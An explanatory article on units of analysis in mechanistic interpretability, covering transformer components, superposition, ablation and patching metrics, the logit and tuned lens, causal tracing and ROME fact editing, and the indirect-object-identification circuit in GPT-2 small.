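# Choosing the unit of analysis in mechanistic interpretability

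## The parts of a language model that can serve as units

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. Training sets the values used in the arithmetic, and no programmer writes down what any of them stands for. Researchers try to work this out after training, mostly for language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

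A mechanistic explanation of a language model names its parts, so a researcher must first decide what counts as a part. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) lists attention heads, individual neurons, directions in vector space and circuits as candidates, and warns that an analysis will fail if it assumes the wrong basic units. For example, a study of single neurons will reveal little if the network stores its information across combinations of them. Many studies nevertheless leave the choice implicit, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) complain in their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. The problem was smaller in 1986, when the paper that made backpropagation the standard training method dealt with networks so small that researchers could inspect every activation and weight. Mueller and colleagues consider that paper arguably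 the first study in mechanistic interpretability.

### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. One example is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a test subject. When GPT-2 small processes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it first encodes the last token, "of", and its position as a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then add to this vector in turn. The running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

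Each layer makes two additions. With h for the residual stream as it enters the layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them as

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each step.)

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads (twelve in GPT-2 small). A head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, forms a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. If a head at "of" gives most of its weight to "Tower", it brings in information about the landmark. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer operate independently and that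 their outputs add up, so a researcher can study one head at a time.

The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, processes each position separately. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is a neuron. Neuron i has the activation

aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · h′ + bᵢ)

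where wᵢ is the neuron's vector of input weights, bᵢ is a constant and σ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone; GPT-2 has a smoothed relative of it. The neuron then adds aᵢ times a fixed output vector to the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at "of" with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. These dot products are the logits. The higher the logit for "Paris", the more probable "Paris" is as the next token.

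### Five kinds of unit

Layers, heads and neurons come with the architecture. Two more kinds of unit do not. A direction is a weighted combination of activations: for a vector d of length 1, the number d · h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … measures how far h points along d, and researchers treat this number as the strength of one concept. A dictionary feature is a unit that a second model learns. The commonest such model, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), rebuilds an activation vector as

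h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

where the f's are many learned directions and nearly all of the strengths z are zero on any one input. A transcoder is a similar model that imitates what an MLP computes, from its input to its output.

Researchers define "neuron" and "feature" in different ways. Mueller and colleagues call any single coordinate of any activation vector a neuron, including the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. Most counts of neurons, like the one below, cover only the hidden units of the MLPs. The meaning of "feature" varies even more. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use it for any subspace of a representation, whether or not people can interpret it, whereas Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict a concept and influence the behaviour connected with that concept.

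| Unit | How many in GPT-2 small | Activation at one token position | Can a researcher list them all? | Native or learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | 768 numbers | Yes | Native |
| Attention head | 144 | 64 numbers, expanded to 768 on output | Yes | Native |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 1 number | Yes | Native |
| Direction | No limit | 1 number | No | Fitted to data |
| Dictionary feature | As many as the dictionary's designer chooses | 1 number | Yes, within one dictionary | Learned |

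The last three columns follow Mueller and colleagues' comparisons between units, which they call mediators because they stand between input and output. A unit's size affects how much a finding about it explains. Layers are coarse units. GPT-2 small has only twelve, so even slow methods are practical, but each layer carries many kinds of information, and learning that a computation happens in layer 8 does not reveal how it works. A head is finer and often has a recognisable role in relating one token to another, but its output is still a whole vector, and Mueller and colleagues judge that heads almost always have several functions. A neuron outputs a single number, so it is about the finest native part.

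If a complete list of units exists, a researcher can test every one. In GPT-2 small, this takes 144 altered runs per prompt for the heads and 36,864 for the neurons, and fast approximations exist. There are too many groups of units to test this way, since a single MLP layer has 2^3,072 possible sets of neurons. Directions form a continuum, so researchers cannot test them all either and have to find good ones by optimisation or by comparing the model's activations on contrasting examples.

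A native unit is certainly part of the model's computation, even if nobody can say what it means. A learned unit is often easier to interpret, but it depends on the training data, the settings and some randomness, and it may misrepresent the original model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that SAE features are not the only possible decomposition of a model's activity, so the evidence does not identify them as the mechanism.

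Mueller and colleagues also ask whether a unit is a causal bottleneck. The whole residual stream after layer 6, taken at every position, is one because all later computation depends on the input only through it. A single head is not a bottleneck, since other heads run alongside it and may carry the same information.

Mueller and colleagues suggest different units for different purposes. For a researcher who wants to explain a behaviour but has no hypothesis about how it works, they suggest starting from fine-grained learned units such as SAE features. To test a specific hypothesis, they prefer subspaces, which are several directions taken together. They consider native parts or whole layers sufficient when the aim is only to find where something happens.

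### Why the axes matter in one place and not in another

A vector of 768 numbers in the residual stream has 768 coordinate axes, but the architecture gives no reason to expect each axis to have a meaning. Every component takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another. Suppose someone rotates all the vectors in the stream, by multiplying every output matrix by a rotation R, and then undoes the rotation in every input matrix. Each coordinate now holds a different number, but the model's predictions are exactly the same, so the original axes are just one of infinitely many equivalent choices.

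Inside the MLP, rotating the activations before the nonlinear function and rotating them back afterwards can change the result, because the function acts on each neuron separately. For example, a ReLU turns the neuron values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the neuron axes affect the computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call axes that the architecture singles out like this a privileged basis. In their view, it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable where such a basis exists, though a privileged basis does not guarantee that concepts will line up with it.

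Despite the rotation argument, the coordinates of the residual stream in trained transformers are special to some extent. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the updates for each dimension separately. They ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes.

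### Misalignment and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, under which the neuron must respond strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation must alter the behaviour connected with each. Researchers now disagree about how many neurons in real models are polysemantic. An example with two neurons is enough to show how polysemanticity can arise.

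Suppose the activations of the two neurons are the coordinates of a point in a plane, with negative values allowed to keep the arithmetic simple. The model stores the concept "French" along (0.6, 0.8) and the concept "plural" along (0.8, −0.6). Neuron 1 has the value 0.6 when only "French" is present and 0.8 when only "plural" is, so it looks polysemantic when viewed alone. But the dot product of the two directions is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the concepts do not interfere. If "French" is present at strength 2 and "plural" at strength 1, the neurons' values are (2, 1). Projecting that point onto the "French" direction gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and projecting it onto "plural" gives 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, which recovers both strengths exactly. The concepts are only misaligned with the neurons, and rotating the axes would separate them.

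When three concepts share the same plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. If only one concept is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU removes the negative readings and leaves the correct answer. If two concepts are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. No rotation can fix this, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. In this arrangement, called superposition, the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, and the concepts interfere when several occur at once.

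Interference between concepts does little harm if the concepts are rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this by training very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When five features were often active, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When five equally important features were each active only 5% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the triangle in the example above. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can hold more features than the two-dimensional case suggests.

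Superposition among neurons therefore implies polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists misalignment as one of three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If misalignment is the only problem, a researcher needs just a better set of axes, no more numerous than the neurons, whereas superposition requires more directions than dimensions, which an SAE supplies. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, though a well-supported one, and the essay gives no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real model.

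### Measuring what a unit does

Researchers look at a unit's activations to see what it responds to, and change them to learn whether the model uses the unit. Ablation replaces the activation with a value that lacks its usual information, such as zero or an average over many inputs. The choice of value can change the result considerably. Activation patching replaces the activation with its value from a run on another input. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", record one head's output at "of", and insert it at the same token in the Eiffel Tower run.

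The effect has to show up in some number, commonly the logit difference: the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. If "Paris" has a logit of 14 and "Rome" 10, the logit difference is 4. Suppose it falls to 1 after the patch. The effect is then 3, by the formula

effect = m(normal run) − m(run with the unit's value replaced)

where m is the logit difference. Mueller and colleagues, who take the formula from causal mediation analysis, call this the indirect effect, meaning the influence of the input that passes through the unit. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, caution that the quantity is less pure than it looks, since it also contains interaction effects and not only the effect through the component under study.

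Two further terms separate what a unit contributes itself from what happens when it is gone. The direct effect is what a component adds to the output score, leaving out its influence on later components. The residual stream is a sum, so this is easy to calculate: take the component's output vector and its dot product with the "Paris" vector minus the "Rome" vector, allowing for the final normalisation. The total effect of an ablation is the whole change in the output when later components are free to respond. A head might have a direct effect of 2 on the logit difference while its ablation costs only 0.5, because later components make up the other 1.5. (In mediation analysis "total effect" has a different meaning, the change in output that follows from changing the input.)

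Most behaviours involve more than one unit. A circuit is a subset of units, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the source of a behaviour. Two scores test the proposal. Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit and M∖C for everything else, and let m(X) be the average logit difference when only the units in X work normally and the experimenter ablates all the others. With every unit ablated, the score is m(∅). Then

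faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit is intact, and should be close to 1. It can exceed 1 if the circuit omits units that push towards the wrong answer. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed, so the ideal score is 0, despite the name. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0, the circuit alone 3.6 and the rest of the model 1, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.25. Some studies report plain differences instead of normalising their scores this way.

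Both scores must be interpreted alongside the circuit's size, because the whole model, treated as a circuit, gets a perfect faithfulness of 1 and a perfect completeness of 0. Mueller and colleagues therefore include sparsity, the use of as little of the model as possible, with faithfulness among their criteria for a good explanation. A circuit can also score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness. If either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst score, because the other head still produces the behaviour when the circuit is removed.

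## Whole layers: locating a computation without explaining it

A researcher can stop a transformer after any layer and check what it would predict, or change one layer and see what happens to the output.

### Reading predictions partway through

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's last step to the residual stream h after any earlier layer:

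LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

where W is the matrix of vocabulary vectors. This amounts to skipping all the remaining layers. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, a researcher might find "Paris" far down the list after layer 4 and at the top after layer 9. In GPT-2, the intermediate predictions do converge fairly steadily on the final one.

The logit lens works less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, applied it to BLOOM and OPT 125M, and in more than half the layers the top prediction was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. At most layers, its average prediction diverged from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of a small model in the open Pythia family and another about 75 times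 larger differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. One cause is that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers, while the logit lens decodes every layer as if it used the last layer's format.

Belrose and colleagues' alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

They trained the matrix A and the vector b to match the model's own final prediction, leaving the model unchanged. Matching the model's prediction instead of the right answer makes the lens less likely to learn information that the model lacks. At every depth, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. The directions that most influenced its output also tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output. Barez and colleagues include both lenses in their 2026 survey of methods. With either lens, a researcher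 can see when a prediction becomes decodable, but not which component produced it, because the residual stream is the sum of everything added so far.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Researchers can test how much a model depends on a layer by skipping it. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) skipped each layer in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. In a second experiment, they swapped neighbouring layers, giving an order such as 1-2-4-3-5. Without retraining, the altered models still gave the same top prediction as the intact model 72–95% of the time.

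The first layer was an exception in every model, since deleting it made the model spread its probability over a great many tokens. In some models, swapping the last two layers had the same effect. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some neighbouring layers can run in either order. Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to the residual stream, which keeps the other layers' contributions available when one layer is skipped and may let later layers partly compensate for the missing one.

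Combining these experiments with measurements on further models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of processing:

- The earliest layers assemble words and names from their pieces. Their attention goes mostly to nearby tokens.
- The next layers build up features of meaning. Probes that test whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences are most accurate near the middle of the model, although the logit lens shows no confident prediction there yet.
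- From about the midpoint, the model turns these features into candidate next tokens. Neurons that promote particular tokens become common and peak at about 85% of the model's depth.
- In the last few layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the prediction sharpens.

The stages are a hypothesis about average trends. Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

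Next-token agreement is also a lenient measure of robustness. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HumanEval, a programming test, after layers were deleted or inserted. This may be because small errors accumulate. If each token independently has a 95% chance of matching the intact model's choice, a 100-token answer matches throughout only 0.6% of the time. But in *From Growing to Looping* (2026), running a block of four middle layers twice, without further training, improved results on simple reasoning tasks.

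Whether a layer counts as redundant depends on the test. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared two tests for similar layers: swapping the positions of two layers, and overwriting one layer with a copy of another. Garcia then deleted the layers that each test marked as redundant and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Qwen3-8B, deleting three layers chosen by the swapping test raised perplexity by 10.2%, compared with 48.1% for three chosen by the copying test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were similar, at 40.3% for the swapping test and 39.1% for the copying test.

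The effects of deleting single layers are not additive. In GPT-2 Medium, deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, a total of 17%, but deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%.

### Tracing one fact

Deletion experiments measure how much a layer matters across all kinds of text. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where a model recalls a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the answer is "Seattle", the steps are:

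1. Run the model normally and store all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model usually fails to give the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token position put back the stored activation from the normal run. Let the rest of the model continue from there.

The effect of the restored activation is

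effect = P(Seattle, noise with one activation restored) − P(Seattle, noise only)

If the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, the effect is 0.4. This activation patching runs in the opposite direction from the Colosseum example, since the researcher inserts good information into a damaged run and measures the gain. A different kind of corruption can produce a different trace.

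Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example) had the largest effect at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 points. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is less surprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

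Meng and colleagues next restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to their work, used runs of ten. The method therefore locates a region of the model rather than a single layer.

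Meng and colleagues then tested whether this effect depended on the MLPs. They restored the residual stream at the last subject token as before, but held the MLP outputs at that position to their values from the noisy run. Restoring an early layer now had little effect, while restoring a later one worked almost as well as before. The clean information apparently had to pass through the middle MLPs to affect the output. Blocking attention in the same way produced no such pattern. They concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers carries those properties to the end of the prompt.

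### Where to edit the fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to change facts by editing a single MLP. Their method, ROME, treats the MLP's second matrix W as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the last subject token form a key k, a pattern across many neurons, and the MLP's output is the value v stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes the matrix to

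W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C is computed from keys in ordinary text and helps limit the damage to other facts, while the vector Λ is chosen so that W′k = v*. In GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over best to rephrased prompts when made in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

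That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the trace of an individual fact predicts the best layer for editing that same fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, traced each one and edited it separately at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

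where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.98.

In GPT-J, larger causal tracing effects did not generally predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

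One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for a trace to explain. But the finding held for other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and left similar subjects alone. It also held in GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset. Hase and colleagues then tried other editing tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The trace never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance, even when they designed the task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible.

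Both sets of results can be true because the experiments measure different things. Causal tracing identifies where activations carry information about a fact during recall. An edit succeeds if it changes the final answer, and it can do that at a different layer. Suppose layers 12 to 16 together add 4 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris". An edit at layer 6 that contributes −7 changes the answer from Seattle to Paris, even if layer 6 originally held nothing about the Space Needle. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact.

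Hase and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the hypothesis. Later layers depend on receiving the right input, so it should matter where information enters the stream. Lad and colleagues' swaps make this less of a concern for neighbouring layers in the middle of the model, but not for distant ones. In any case, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact in the edited layer. Causal tracing did still help identify the last subject token as a good position for edits.

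### Do newer models recall facts the same way?

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models. GPT and Llama models again showed strong effects in early MLPs. In models based on Qwen, including a small DeepSeek model, the strongest effects came from attention in the earliest layers. The four models the paper presents in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in much larger ones.

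The Qwen result also depends on the method. Restoring early attention had a large effect, but holding it at its noisy values made little difference. Choe and colleagues decided that this blocking step had failed to suppress attention properly. They instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. By this measure, early attention mattered more than the MLPs.

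*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* had found a similar conflict in GPT-J but resolved it the other way. Restoring early attention had a strong effect there too, but the blocking test suggested that attention was not an important route for recall. The paper's explanation was that early attention probably helps the model recognise a name made of several tokens. This might also explain some of the Qwen result, since a model has to identify the subject before it can retrieve anything about it.

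### Controls of the same size

Ablating a part of the model can do damage because the model loses what that part computed. It can also do damage simply by pushing the residual stream away from its usual values at a sensitive point. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, propose a control that separates the two. Replacing an output x with its average x̄ changes the residual stream by

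Δ = x̄ − x

The control adds the entries of Δ in a shuffled order. If Δ is (3, −1, 0), the control might be (0, 3, −1), which has the same length and is added at the same place but no longer corresponds to what the model computed there. The content effect is the damage from the real ablation minus the damage from the control.

Kousar and Zia tested image classifiers by ablating the part of each block that moves information between regions of the image. In MambaVision-T, which combines attention with another mechanism, a real ablation lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. Shuffled changes did almost as much harm. The average content effect, which is the difference between real and shuffled changes, was between −0.044 and +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the content effect reached 4.2 points for one block, which shows that the control can detect lost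 content. Part of the contrast between the models arises because ablating MambaVision-T's blocks does so little damage.

Ablating blocks one at a time also failed to show their joint effect. Removing all the MambaVision blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as removing each one separately did in total, and far more than shuffled changes to the same blocks did.

Researchers have begun to use related controls on language models. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) corrects its deletion effects with a random baseline, though each of its test sets has only six questions. Without such a control, the damage from deleting a language model's first layer could reflect either what the layer computes or the model's sensitivity to any large change at that point.

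### Many functions in one layer

Even a well-controlled ablation of a whole layer cannot separate the functions inside it. Suppose one head carries the landmark's identity to the end of the Eiffel Tower prompt, while some neurons in the same layer track grammar. If deleting the layer lowers the probability of "Paris", the cause could be the loss of the landmark's identity, the damaged grammar or both. Restoring a whole layer's activations has the same problem, because it brings back everything the layer holds about "The Space Needle", including its spelling and the fact that it is a building.

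Functions in the same layer can also work against each other. In Microsoft's best-performing Phi models, Lad and colleagues classified nearly 15% of the neurons per layer as promoting particular tokens and 25% as suppressing them. Deleting a layer removes both groups, so a small change in the output may mean either that the layer did little or that two large contributions cancelled out.

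## Attention heads and the name-completion circuit

Splitting a layer's attention into its heads gives researchers smaller units whose roles they can often describe. In 2022, researchers studied individual heads to identify most of the computation GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name.

### Where to look and what to copy

A head has two jobs. It decides how much weight each earlier position gets, and it determines what information to take from those positions. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i, after normalisation. In GPT-2 small, the head compares position i with each position j up to and including i by computing a score:

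sᵢⱼ = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) / 8

Here xᵢW_Q is the query and xⱼW_K is the key. Each has 64 numbers, and 8 is the square root of 64. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. For example, if the only positions were "Mary" and "John", scores of 2 and 0 would give them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Researchers say that the head attends to "Mary". Its output is then

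outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

where W_V compresses the residual stream to 64 numbers, the value, and W_O expands the result back to 768.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues combined the four matrices into two. The query-key matrix W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ controls which positions the head attends to, and the output-value matrix W_OV = W_V W_O controls what it copies from them. Researchers can study the two matrices separately. If the attention weights are held fixed, for instance, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream.

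This separation explains some odd errors in one-layer models. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases it attends to "keep", and what it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

In models with more layers, an earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's query, key or value. Changes to the query or key affect which positions the later head attends to, and changes to the value affect what it copies.

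### Induction heads

Induction heads continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they raise the probability of "sat". This takes two heads in different layers. At the first "sat", a previous-token head adds the information that the preceding token was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "sat" and copies it to the output.

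Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) defined induction heads as heads that attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token they attend to. They tested for both properties on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the model cannot rely on phrases memorised in training. They also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. Ablating the heads greatly reduced this improvement in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

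Later ablations extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. These sequences suit induction particularly well, so the result does not show that induction heads explain most in-context learning in ordinary text.

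### Tracing a name backwards through the model

For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how the model does it. Across 100,000 such prompts, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

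Their main method, path patching, measures the influence of one component on another along a chosen route. To test whether head 9.9 affects the output directly, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving head 9.9 its output from the three-name prompt. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs respond.
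3. Measure how much the logit difference changes.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route that passes through them. To test an effect on a later head's query instead, the researcher records that query in step 2, inserts it into a new run on the original prompt, and recomputes everything after it.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Patching head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. At the final "to", these heads attended mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues applied each head's output-value matrix to the residual stream at a name. The name was among the five most strongly promoted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

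Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They used path patching into the name movers' queries and identified four heads, which they named S-inhibition heads (S for subject). Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect their values there. They found duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first "John", and induction heads, which attend to the word after it, "went". They then patched the induction heads' keys at "went" and found two previous-token heads.

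| Group | Heads | Position of output | Attends mainly to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | this name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | the same, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | avoid "John" and its first position |
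| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | mostly contributes when the name movers are ablated |

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 fit their groups only loosely because their attention is more diffuse. The induction heads unexpectedly help mark "John" as a repeated name instead of predicting "went" again. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers make the prediction less confident, which would limit the penalty when it is wrong.

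### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

The S-inhibition heads supply two signals. The token signal identifies the name to avoid, and the position signal identifies the place to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues inserted the heads' outputs from prompts in which one or both signals were different. The results fit the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed one. With only the position signal reversed, the formula gives −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John".

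The head-level circuit correctly showed the route of the position signal but not its content. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to depend mainly on the distance between the two "Johns". Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it instead depends on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". They got this idea from an SAE, then tested it without one by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had different names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained, measured relative to setting those outputs to zero. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", 43% remained.

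### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced all attention-head outputs outside the circuit with averages from three-name prompts and left the MLPs intact. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. This percentage changes with the ablation method.

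Their test of completeness was stricter than the score defined earlier. It removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and asks whether the two still perform alike:

incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

where F is the average logit difference. If K is the entire circuit, this is the earlier completeness score without the normalisation. The circuit did well when K was a random set or one of the groups in the table. But a search for the worst case found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing.

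The third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to matter. A head passes if removing it noticeably changes the score after some other set of heads has been removed. For example, removing head 8.10 after the other three S-inhibition heads lowers the circuit's score from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some backup heads barely reached that threshold.

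A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, making it more faithful than the 26-head circuit. However, removing random sets or whole groups of heads more easily showed that it was incomplete.

The circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

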